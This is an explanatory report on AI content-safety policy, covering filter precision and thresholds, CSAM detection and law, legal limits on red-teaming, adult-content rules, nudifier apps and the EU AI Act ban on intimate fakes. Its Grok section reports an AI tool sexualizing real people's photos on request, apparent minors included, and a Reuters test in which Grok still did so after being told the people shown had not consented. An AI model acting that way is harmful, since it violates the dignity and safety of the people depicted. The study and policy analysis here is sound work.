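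A provider planning to use this filter on generated pictures should run its own test first. Of the training images that people labeled, 99% were real photographs or text on a plain background. The designers chose these because synthetic images in earlier datasets were often blurry. That choice suits a service that checks uploads, but it's less obviously right for checking an image generator's output. *ShieldGemma 2*, by contrast, describes a filter intended for both natural and synthetic images.

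A written policy doesn't settle borderline cases either. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran three existing filters on the same requests and replies and found that the filters often disagreed. One filter has three possible verdicts and the others have two each, which makes twelve combinations. The researchers sorted these into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, and trained a new filter to predict the level and a continuous risk score.

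Human annotators mostly agreed with the ordering. When shown two items from different levels, they judged the higher-level one riskier 71% of the time, called it a tie 18% of the time and judged the lower-level one riskier 11% of the time. A provider could send the middle levels to human reviewers and automate the rest. But the levels began as a measure of how much the filters disagreed, not of severity, so a crude joke and an ambiguous question about poisons could both land in the middle.

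### Why most flags can be wrong

Singh and colleagues also ran their filter on harmless exam questions, diagrams and scanned documents. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of them on average, and documents caused most of the errors, perhaps because forms can resemble private information. Whether that error rate is tolerable depends on how rare prohibited content is.

A filter with a low false alarm rate can still flag mostly allowed images when prohibited ones are rare. Suppose that users make a million images, of which 100 are prohibited, and that the filter catches 95% of prohibited images and wrongly flags 0.5% of allowed ones. It flags 95 prohibited images and about 5,000 allowed ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images are actually prohibited.

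The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prohibited share) / (recall × prohibited share + false alarm rate × allowed share)

Suppose a filter catches 95% of prohibited images and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones, and that one image in 10,000 is prohibited. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are actually prohibited, is (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.9999), or about 1.9%. If a quarter of the images were prohibited, as might happen in a test with hostile prompts, the same filter would have a precision of 98%. A vendor can therefore report high precision on a benchmark for a filter whose flags are nearly always wrong in ordinary use.

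The table shows how moving the threshold changes the filter's results on the same million images. The recall and false alarm rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Prohibited images missed | Allowed images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 1 | About 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
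| High | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | About 500 | 14% |
| Very high | 60% | 0.005% | 40 | About 50 | 55% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches four more prohibited images but flags about 15,000 more allowed ones. That might be worthwhile for the worst categories but unreasonable for mild gore.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only declines to show a picture, a wrong flag wastes a few seconds and mildly irritates the user. Wrongly suspending the account does much more harm. A provider can use one score for several purposes, blocking the image at a medium threshold and suspending the user only after a very high score and a human review.

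Human reviewers can't check every flag. At the same invented rates and 4 billion images a week, the medium threshold would wrongly flag about 20 million. Checking those at 30 seconds each would take more than 4,000 full-time reviewers.

A second automatic check can reduce the load. If a slower model re-examines the 5,095 flagged images, keeping 95% of the correct flags and discarding 95% of the wrong ones, about 90 correct flags and 250 wrong ones remain. Precision rises from 1.9% to about 26%, but the system misses five more images. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because different models often misclassify the same picture. This arrangement blocks an image only when both checks agree, whereas OpenAI's lets any check block, which favors recall but produces more false alarms.

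A better classifier avoids that trade-off. For example, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, which would nearly double precision (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). OpenAI also published detailed figures on the classifier's precision and recall, which is rare in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that other organizations need such figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers.

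## Screening for sexual content involving minors

The major providers ban sexual content involving minors in text, images and sound, whatever the reason for the request. They don't accept a fictional setting or anyone's consent as a justification. In most other categories, a good reason can make a request acceptable, such as when a novelist needs a murder scene.

OpenAI prohibits using its services to sexualize anyone under 18. It also bans grooming, sexual roleplay involving minors, and child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated." A chatbot can still discuss the subject for other purposes, such as helping a mother report abuse or explaining puberty to a 12-year-old.

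### Why fiction and consent make no difference

A total ban is easiest to justify for sexual photographs of real children. Making one involves abuse, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the child is harmed again each time someone looks at it. When someone uses AI to turn a child's ordinary school photo into a sexual image, that child is also a victim.

Screening for sexual images of invented children needs a different justification from screening for images of real children. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, argues that systems producing such material risk normalizing and perpetuating sexual violence against children, even if the material is wholly synthetic. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), however, the US Supreme Court called the link between virtual images and actual abuse "contingent and indirect" and struck down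 a ban on images that only appeared to show minors. Since then, image generators have given rise to a practical argument that doesn't depend on that link, which is that investigators can mistake realistic fakes for photographs and lose time searching for a child who doesn't exist.

The argument is weakest for written fiction. Writing a story harms nobody, and the Court noted in the same case that Shakespeare's Juliet is 13. But a provider sees only the text, so it can't tell whether a character is invented or is the user's niece, or whether the user plans to show the text to a child. An exception for fiction would also be easy to exploit, because anyone can call a request a story. The ban probably stops some serious writing about adolescence, and companies seem to have accepted that.

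Providers also can't make an exception for consent. EU law lets member states choose not to criminalise some private images that teenagers above the age of consent made and kept by agreement, but a provider has no dependable way to check the teenagers' ages, whether they agreed, or whether the images stayed private.

### What the law covers in each modality

Criminal law on sexual content involving minors mostly covers images. The table compares the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which sets minimum rules for member states, with US federal law and UK law.

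| Material | EU directive | US federal law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Realistic synthetic image | Crime, though states may exempt some purely private material | Crime if it alters an identifiable child's image or looks like a real child; otherwise depends on obscenity | Crime; the law treats it much like a photograph |
| Drawing or cartoon | Crime only if realistic; national laws vary | Crime if obscene | Crime to possess if pornographic, obscene and sexually explicit |
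| Text | Not covered; national laws vary | Obscenity law only | Obscenity law covers publication; possessing a manual on abusing children is a crime |
| Audio without pictures | Not covered; national laws vary | Obscenity law only | Obscenity law covers publication |

The law on synthetic images is least settled in the US. After the 2002 ruling, Congress wrote a narrower definition that covers computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and a separate law on obscene depictions that doesn't require the child to exist. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that the Constitution protected a man's possession of obscene AI-generated images at home, but not their production or distribution. Prosecutors appealed. The ruling offers little protection to a company that runs an image generator, because the company produces images and distributes them to customers.

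The text row shows the largest gap between law and policy. Much of the fiction that providers refuse to write would be legal for a person to write in the United States, but it might not be elsewhere. Germany criminalizes distributing some written material, and Canada's definition of child pornography expressly includes writing and audio recordings. A provider that sells one chatbot in all these countries would have trouble maintaining a different rule for each, so it tends to follow the strictest law.

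The 2026 EU regulation applies to AI systems rather than files. It bans systems intended to generate CSAM, as well as systems that could foreseeably generate it and lack adequate safeguards. Member states' criminal law still applies, so the same conduct can violate both the regulation and national law.

### Removing illegal images from training data

The best-known failure to keep CSAM out of training data involved LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train several image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

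In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he had used automated scores and hash matching to find 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a list of links to images. Outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. Fewer than one entry in a million was suspected, so a developer checking a random sample would almost certainly have found none.

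LAION, the German nonprofit that published the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organizations, although it thought many were already dead. The cleaning did not change models already trained using the old list, and people had downloaded many copies of those models.

Even after known illegal files are removed, an image model could still generate sexual images of children by combining things it learned separately, as it does when it draws an astronaut on a horse. Thorn (2025), a nonprofit that builds child-protection software, therefore advises developers to keep material about children apart from adult sexual material in training data. A developer can do that by removing either the adult material, as Runway does, or the material about children.

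*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested removing images of children from training data. The best detection method found 94% of them but required a lot of computing. If a billion training images included 50 million of children, that method would miss 3 million. The researchers then trained models on filtered data and checked whether the models could still draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in they chose for ethical and legal reasons. The filtering gave limited protection when the provider kept control of the model and none for open-weight models, which users can retrain. It also made the models worse at ordinary pictures of children, which would affect harmless uses such as making birthday invitations.

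Cleaning the training data probably does even less for text. A language model learns about children from school stories and parenting advice, and about sex from novels and health pages, and no developer could remove all of these without ruining the model. Text products therefore depend more on training the model to refuse and on checks during use.

### Matching known files

Hash matching is the most reliable check, but it finds only files that someone has already identified. A provider needs matching software and a list of hashes, which often come from different organizations. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*, eligible companies can license Microsoft's PhotoDNA software through the Tech Coalition, an industry group. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) supplies hash lists, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline,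 offers small companies a matching service that needs little technical skill.

One of NCMEC's lists covers AI-generated material, so if someone reports a newly generated image and NCMEC lists it, the image can be caught when another person uploads it elsewhere.

These tools work on pictures and video. The guide recommends no hash list for text or sound, and one for text would be of little use because a file would no longer match after a few words were changed. Text products that accept uploads still need image checks. OpenAI has found users uploading illegal images to get written material about them, and it uses hash matching and an image classifier to stop such requests before the model responds. Runway checks everything its users upload against databases of known CSAM and uses a classifier to detect new material.

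### OpenAI's classifier for new images

Until November 2026, companies had to choose a classifier for new material with almost no published evidence of how well any of them worked. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes this partly to how few companies sell tools to detect CSAM. Makers of general AI models, by contrast, compete for developers, who can reward the more open companies. Publishing results also exposes a company to criticism that competitors that don't publish avoid.

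On November 16, OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with a model card describing the classifier's training, performance and limits. It was the first model card for a CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, built the classifier into its review tool, Coop, for the launch.

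OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from NCMEC, using restricted data from past cases. Its main score estimates whether an image is CSAM, and a separate signal indicates whether AI may have made the image, which could help investigators decide which cases may involve a real child who needs rescuing. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the field lacks common standards, so a result can depend on which definition of CSAM the labels follow. For instance, an obscene cartoon falls outside the main US definition but may be illegal to possess in Britain.

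OpenAI tested the classifier offline on labeled images that it had kept out of training, including photographs and AI-generated material. Because the labels show which images are abusive, this kind of test can measure recall. The estimate of 48% fewer flags than the old tool came from a live evaluation on images that people had uploaded.

If the new classifier finds the same abusive images with only 52 flags for every 100 the old tool raised, then at least 48 of those 100 were wrong. The number could be much higher, since flags would fall by the same amount if precision rose from 5% to about 10%. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive uploads both tools missed.

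As the card explains, precision in the offline evaluation may be very different from precision on real traffic, where abusive images are rarer.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives a figure from each:

- Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models for developers, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
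- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

These results measure different things, so ranking them would be a mistake. The figure from fal is close to precision at a high threshold, and SafetyKit's is recall for one kind of image. The invideo figure depends on the company's own rules for banning people, so it is the least informative about the classifier.

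### Which children the classifier misses

The most troubling result in the card is that the classifier missed CSAM showing Black children more often than CSAM showing children of other races. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images of Black children and between 10% and 16% of the others, which made an abusive image of a Black child roughly two and a half to four times as likely to get through.

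The cause isn't known. The researchers note that OpenAI relies on data from third parties, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, may perform differently. US racial categories are also a poor measure of how someone looks, so the tags could hide differences within each group. Still, a gap this large should affect how companies use the tool. A company that blocks only high-scoring images and sends nothing else to reviewers would protect some children less than others.

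Lowering the flagging threshold for every image should reduce misses, but it would add wrong flags and might not close the gap between racial groups. Setting a different threshold for each group would require software to guess a child's race, and some guesses would be wrong. Better training data seems more promising, but few organizations can legally hold it.

According to ROOST, the card also discloses that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. A company could run it on individual frames, but the published results don't show how well that would work.

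Both assessments rightly praise OpenAI for publishing its results, since other providers might have the same racial gap without outsiders being able to tell. However, the assessments aren't fully independent, because Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, is at ROOST, which was OpenAI's launch partner. Neither assessment reran the tests. The model card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research under Rebecca Portnoff on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

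The classifier is free, but OpenAI approves only organizations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. That condition makes sense because a score alone doesn't establish that an image is illegal.

### Judging age and context in text

Image classifiers cannot screen written stories, and the words that matter in a story are often ordinary. A keyword filter would flag a sex-education leaflet, a court judgment or a survivor's memoir that mentions a child's age and a sexual act. The rule has to depend on whether the passage, read in context, sexualizes the child.

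Age is also hard to establish. Software can estimate age from a face and body in a picture, though with errors around 18. A text may give an age, imply one or never mention it. A couple "in their last year of school" could be 17 or 18. In roleplay, the only clue to a character's age may have come forty messages earlier, so a filter that reads one message at a time would miss it.

A policy should tell reviewers what to do when a character's stated age conflicts with the rest of the description, and whether to refuse when age is uncertain. Refusing sexual roleplay when age is unclear does little harm, but the same approach would hurt users of a health app, where a worried 15-year-old may be asking about contraception.

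OpenAI's rules prohibit exposing minors to sexual content, so a scene between two adult characters can be acceptable for an adult user but prohibited for a minor. An image classifier that checks only the output can't enforce that distinction.

OpenAI checks prompts, runs classifiers that consider context, monitors for abuse, and has people review what the classifiers flag. Developers who build on its models can use the text category for sexual content involving minors in its free moderation service. But OpenAI warns them that the service is no substitute for dedicated detection of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and its moderation guide instructs them not to send suspected CSAM images to the service. A company that accepts both text and images therefore needs a separate process for suspected CSAM images.

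Spoken roleplay raises the same problems as written roleplay, and the synthetic voice may also sound like a child's. The safest course is to offer only adult-sounding voices in products that allow romantic conversation, which avoids having to judge a voice's age during a live call.

### Reporting and what the totals count

A company covered by US law must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline when it learns of the material on its service, but federal law doesn't require it to search for such material. If the government ordered the searches, defendants could argue that the company was acting as an agent of the government and needed a warrant.

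Providers' own practices are usually broader. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it reports all instances of CSAM, including uploads and requests, and bans the accounts. It also bans accounts for fictional roleplay and stories that sexualize minors, but reports them only when apparent CSAM is involved. A policy violation therefore doesn't always lead to a report, particularly for text.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder first response for people who use ChatGPT to look for abusive material. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT now shows a warning and directs them to specialist help, and OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI consulted the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent abuse. OpenAI presumably expects that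 some people will stop if offered help early, while an immediate ban might just send them to another service.

People arguing about how fast the problem is growing often cite figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of child sexual abuse imagery in 2025, about 7% more than in 2024. It also found 3,440 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, compared with about 67,000 in 2024.

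None of these numbers measures how much material exists. An IWF report usually refers to a web page, which may hold one image or thousands, and the total depends partly on where the IWF's analysts look. The rise in videos is too large for that alone to explain, and it coincided with much better video generators.

NCMEC's count of AI-related reports is very weak evidence of what people were making with AI. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in data it collected for training. Those files were already online when Amazon collected them, and the count mostly reflects that one large company had started checking its data and reporting what it found.

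ROOST warns that hotline figures depend on how much companies detect and report. A small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report little or nothing. If free tools lead more of these providers to report, the totals could rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

Companies also don't consistently tell NCMEC whether the material is AI-generated. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require them to. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* objects that reviewers would have to study distressing images more closely to judge whether they are AI-generated, and that companies could face penalties for honest mistakes. Both objections seem fair. A reporting field that allowed "unknown" would give investigators some of the benefit without forcing reviewers to guess.

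### Why companies can't fully test their own safeguards

A company can test whether an image generator will make violent pictures by requesting thousands of them and counting how many it produces. It can't safely test for sexual content involving minors this way, because each time the safeguard fails, the tester creates an image that may be illegal.

Providers publish more about their detection tools than about their generators because detection tools are easier to test. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) can lawfully hold existing abuse material, so OpenAI could measure its classifier with NCMEC's help. No comparable collection shows what a new generator might produce.

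OpenAI said in 2025 that the US ban on possessing or creating CSAM makes it illegal to red-team models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) with such material, even if it is simulated. The law offers a defense to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but testers making thousands of attempts could not rely on it. OpenAI has supported a New York bill that would protect companies' good-faith work on detecting and reporting CSAM. In April 2026 it also proposed broader changes to US law on AI-generated CSAM, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026).

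Under recital 13 of the European Union's 2026 regulation, the ban on AI systems that generate CSAM should not prevent the use of a system where national law provides a "without right" defense. The recital mentions legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban. The defense takes its name from the 2011 directive, which requires states to punish only conduct committed "without right."

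The recital is of limited help to testers because it explains the law without creating a defense by itself, and it refers back to national law. A company testing a model in several member states would need to confirm that each one recognizes the defense. Otherwise, a test that is acceptable under the AI Act could still be a crime in the country where the tester is located.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorized testers. These testers could then check whether a model's safeguards hold without committing an offense. The government also said it would bring in experts to design ways to secure the material and protect the testers.

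Authorization gives a tester more certainty than a legal defense, which the tester might have to prove in court after an arrest. But if only the largest developers qualify, smaller ones will have to rely on indirect tests, such as the one involving a child wearing glasses. These tests can show that a filter fails to remove a concept, but not how often a commercial product would produce CSAM.

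## Setting rules on adult sexual content and intimate fakes

Consent can matter when sexual content depicts adults. A policy has to decide whether adult users may have such content at all and, separately, whether the content shows an identifiable person who did not agree to it.

A filter that only looks for nudity treats adult sexual content and intimate fakes as one problem and gets both wrong. It blocks a life-drawing exercise with an invented model, and it passes an edited photo that puts a real colleague in a bikini on a hotel bed. A company may reasonably refuse all erotica or allow it, but either way it needs a rule against edited photos like this one.

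### What providers allow adults to have

Providers' rules on adult sexual content range from a broad ban at Anthropic to no general ban at SpaceXSI. Companies whose models generate only pictures, songs or voices tend to be strict.

OpenAI's usage policy has no general ban on adult sexual content, but ChatGPT restricts it. In February 2025 the company relaxed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that the new version classed only sexual content involving minors as "prohibited." It allowed written erotica in some contexts, such as creative writing, but a user who simply asked for it could still expect a refusal.

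In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "erotica for verified adults" from December, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reported. According to TechSpot, he presented the plan as allowing erotica, not turning ChatGPT into a porn generator. OpenAI delayed the launch twice. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* said that other work mattered to more users and that "getting the experience right will take more time."

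In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September the feature still had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied. The November update to OpenAI's usage policies did not address the subject.

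### Adult choice against a ban

Altman defended the plan by saying that a company should "treat adult users like adults." Erotic fiction about invented adults is legal in most countries where these products are sold, and bookshops sell a great deal of it. A ban also affects people who aren't looking for arousal, such as a novelist writing a sex scene between married characters or someone with a question about sex after surgery. The internal rules can make exceptions for them, but filters apply these poorly.

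A ban by the large companies doesn't remove the demand for sexual content. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) quotes the futurist Tracey Follows, who expects smaller, "less corporatized" firms to take over the market. Those firms may well spend less on age checks and on protecting real people from intimate fakes.

The main argument for a ban is that providers can't yet reliably tell adults from children. Axios reported that OpenAI's age prediction had an error rate above 10%. If the software mistook that share of teenagers for adults, a service with ten million teenage users would open its erotica to more than a million of them. The company could require stronger proof of age from everyone, but then adults would have to hand over an identity document to read erotica.

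In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a stricter version of ChatGPT without romantic language (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). By October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested that version and found that its guardrails did not work as promised, according to Dupré (2026), *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

Opponents also worry that users will become attached to chatbots. About one in five American adults have chatted with an AI system to simulate a romantic partner, according to a Brigham Young University institute that Axios cites. That figure doesn't show whether the behavior harms anyone, so OpenAI's wish for research first seems fair. The investor Mark Cuban argued on commercial grounds that parents will abandon ChatGPT as soon as they think their children could get past the age check (Roytburg, 2025,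 *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). His argument applies much more strongly to a company that sells to schools than to a fiction-writing service that only accepts adults.

### Why text is usually freer than images

Much of the difference between the rules for text and images comes from what else a model could do with the same ability. Being able to write a sex scene about invented people does little to help a model harm a real person. An image model that can draw a convincing naked body can put any face on it, including the face of the user's neighbor if the product accepts uploaded photos. Refusing to draw any nudity is a crude protection, but it works even when the software can't identify the person.

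Another reason for stricter rules on explicit pictures than on explicit text is that age is harder to judge in a picture. A story can state that both characters are 35, but a filter that allows explicit pictures of adults has to distinguish a 19-year-old from a 16-year-old by appearance. A provider that bans all explicit pictures doesn't have to make that judgment.

Voice falls between text and images. An erotic script read in a synthetic voice that doesn't resemble a real person exposes no one, much like written text. But many products' preset voices come from hired actors, who may not have agreed to their use in sexual content. Spoken conversation may also encourage attachment more than written conversation, though the research OpenAI wanted would have to confirm that.

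A sensible default for a general-purpose product is to allow written erotica about fictional adults if the product has a reliable age check, and to refuse to generate explicit images wherever users can upload a photo.

### Apps that digitally undress people

The second question became urgent because of "nudifiers," apps that turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The software deletes the clothed area and uses an image model to fill the gap with an invented body that matches the pose, skin tone and lighting. It leaves the face unchanged, which is why other people believe the picture.

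Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a typical service for making sexualized deepfakes. Users need only an email address, get the first few pictures free, and never need the consent of the person shown. Such apps had spread for years and were simple enough for children to use on classmates. Most were small, obscure businesses, but the largest public scandal involved a product with tens of millions of users.

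### The Grok episode

In December 2025 xAI (now SpaceXSI) opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users, according to Virginia's later lawsuit. On the social network X, a user could reply to somebody's photo, mention Grok and type an instruction such as "put her in a bikini." Older nudifiers left users to distribute the results themselves, but Grok posted the edited picture publicly in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. The target was often someone who had only posted a holiday photo.

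Three outside groups estimated the scale by sampling Grok's public posts:

| Who counted | Sample and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit | 20,000 images, December 25 to January 1 | About 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| *The New York Times* | Posts over nine days, about 4.4 million images in all | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
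| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit | 20,000 images from about 4.6 million over eleven days | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualized; about 23,000 of these appeared to show children |

The percentages differ partly because the two organizations used different definitions. The newspaper counted only women and chose a cautious estimate, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or a sexual pose. The Center also didn't look at the users' prompts or the original photos, so its count of 3 million includes invented people and perhaps some users who edited pictures of themselves.

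The Center found 101 sexualized images of apparent children in its sample and scaled up to estimate that Grok generated about 23,000 in eleven days. Because of sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is appalling for one product. But Vergnolle (2026) overstates the finding in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* by writing that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, since the total could be lower and an image of a child in a bikini isn't illegal in every country.

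xAI responded in stages. Around January 9 it limited image features on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the volume but left the ability in place for anyone with a credit card. On January 14 it announced the block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too. It also said it would stop users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal.

The block was incomplete. In early February, Reuters published a test in which its reporters uploaded photos of themselves and one another to Grok and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round. The sample is small, but the method is a good one for any provider to copy because the subjects were in fact willing adults and the test harmed nobody. No equivalent test exists for images of children. In June, International Business Times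 UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit fakes still on the platform.

Governments reacted quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom opened an investigation of X under Britain's Online Safety Act on January 12, and on January 26 the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Penalties have taken longer, and in December 2026 Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

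In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that, to win users, the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. SpaceXSI replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man on the same theory, after he allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

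The tool followed plain one-line requests from the public millions of times and published the results itself. Users typed those requests, and some committed crimes, but "bad actors found ways" is a poor description of what happened, because the product's design was the deciding factor. European lawmakers based their new rule on design.

### The EU prohibition

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make intimate fakes. The ban comes from the 2026 amending regulation that also covers child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their consent.

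A provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) breaks the rule in either of two cases:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose. This covers the nudifier apps.
2. The system's design or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. This covers general chatbots and image generators.

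The second case applies only if both of its parts are true. A general image generator that could draw a nude of a real person is lawful if its safeguards are good enough, and a single result that nobody can repeat isn't a violation. The ban applies only when companies put a system on the market or into service, so they can still develop the underlying capability.

The rule for deployers, who use a system that someone else provides, is narrower. They break it only if they use a system *for the purpose of* making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for shampoo posters does not break the rule, even if the system accidentally produces a nude image. The AI Act's general definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photo would probably be dealt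 with under criminal law instead.

Under the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a depiction counts as realistic if the person's face, voice or body appears "in a credible real-life manner." The setting doesn't have to be believable, so a photographic nude of a real minister riding a dragon would still count. A body that differs from her real one would also count, but a cartoonish or physically impossible one does not.

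Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it has to cover the particular generation or manipulation. Someone who posed for nude photographs has not thereby agreed to an AI video based on them. A company whose product is designed to make sexual content depicting real people, for instance for adult performers licensing their own image, needs a reliable way to collect consent and prove it later. A tick box labelled "I have permission" would hardly meet that standard, since it is ticked by the user rather than the person depicted.

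The ban doesn't apply to nudes of people who aren't identifiable or to medical simulations made with the patient's consent. It also doesn't cover edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening an existing nude.

The recitals also exempt realistic, partially nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible, and this exclusion matters more, given the Grok scandal. Intimate parts include exposed buttocks and nipples, but a photo of a colleague edited to show them in an ordinary bikini would usually be outside the ban. So of the 3 million images that prompted the law, a large share of those showing adults might not violate it. A provider that copies the EU definition into its own policy would permit the kind of edits that caused the scandal. SpaceXSI's present ban on undressing people is better in this respect, and a good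 internal rule would prohibit sexualizing a real person without consent, whatever the clothing covers.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies, but the lower one for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €700 million, while a nudifier business with €2 million could owe at most €140,000. The nudifier business might treat that fine as a cost of trading, though authorities can also order a system off the market.

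Köver describes enforcement as mainly a task for national authorities, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency. This is true for small apps built on another company's model, but the European Union's AI Office is solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also has powers over AI inside the largest online platforms. Grok on X fits both descriptions, so the AI Office would handle it. Small anonymous sites outside Europe will be the hardest to reach, whoever is in charge.

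### Are "reasonable and adequate" safeguards defined?

The article doesn't define the phrase, which leaves providers unsure what could expose them to a fine of 7% of turnover. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects member states' comments from February 2026, before the law passed. Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful wording to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law, and Finland opposed adding new prohibitions at that stage because they would delay the rest of the package.

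Under Recital 12, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from generating the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that it will, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and giving people a way to report misuse. A provider that runs the system itself may also need to track misuse. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases its model, which matters most for models anyone can download.

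Recital 14 addresses the related complaint that a vague ban will suppress lawful expression. According to the recital, the interference is proportionate because the rule covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes consensual material, and requires only reasonable and adequate measures from providers of general systems.

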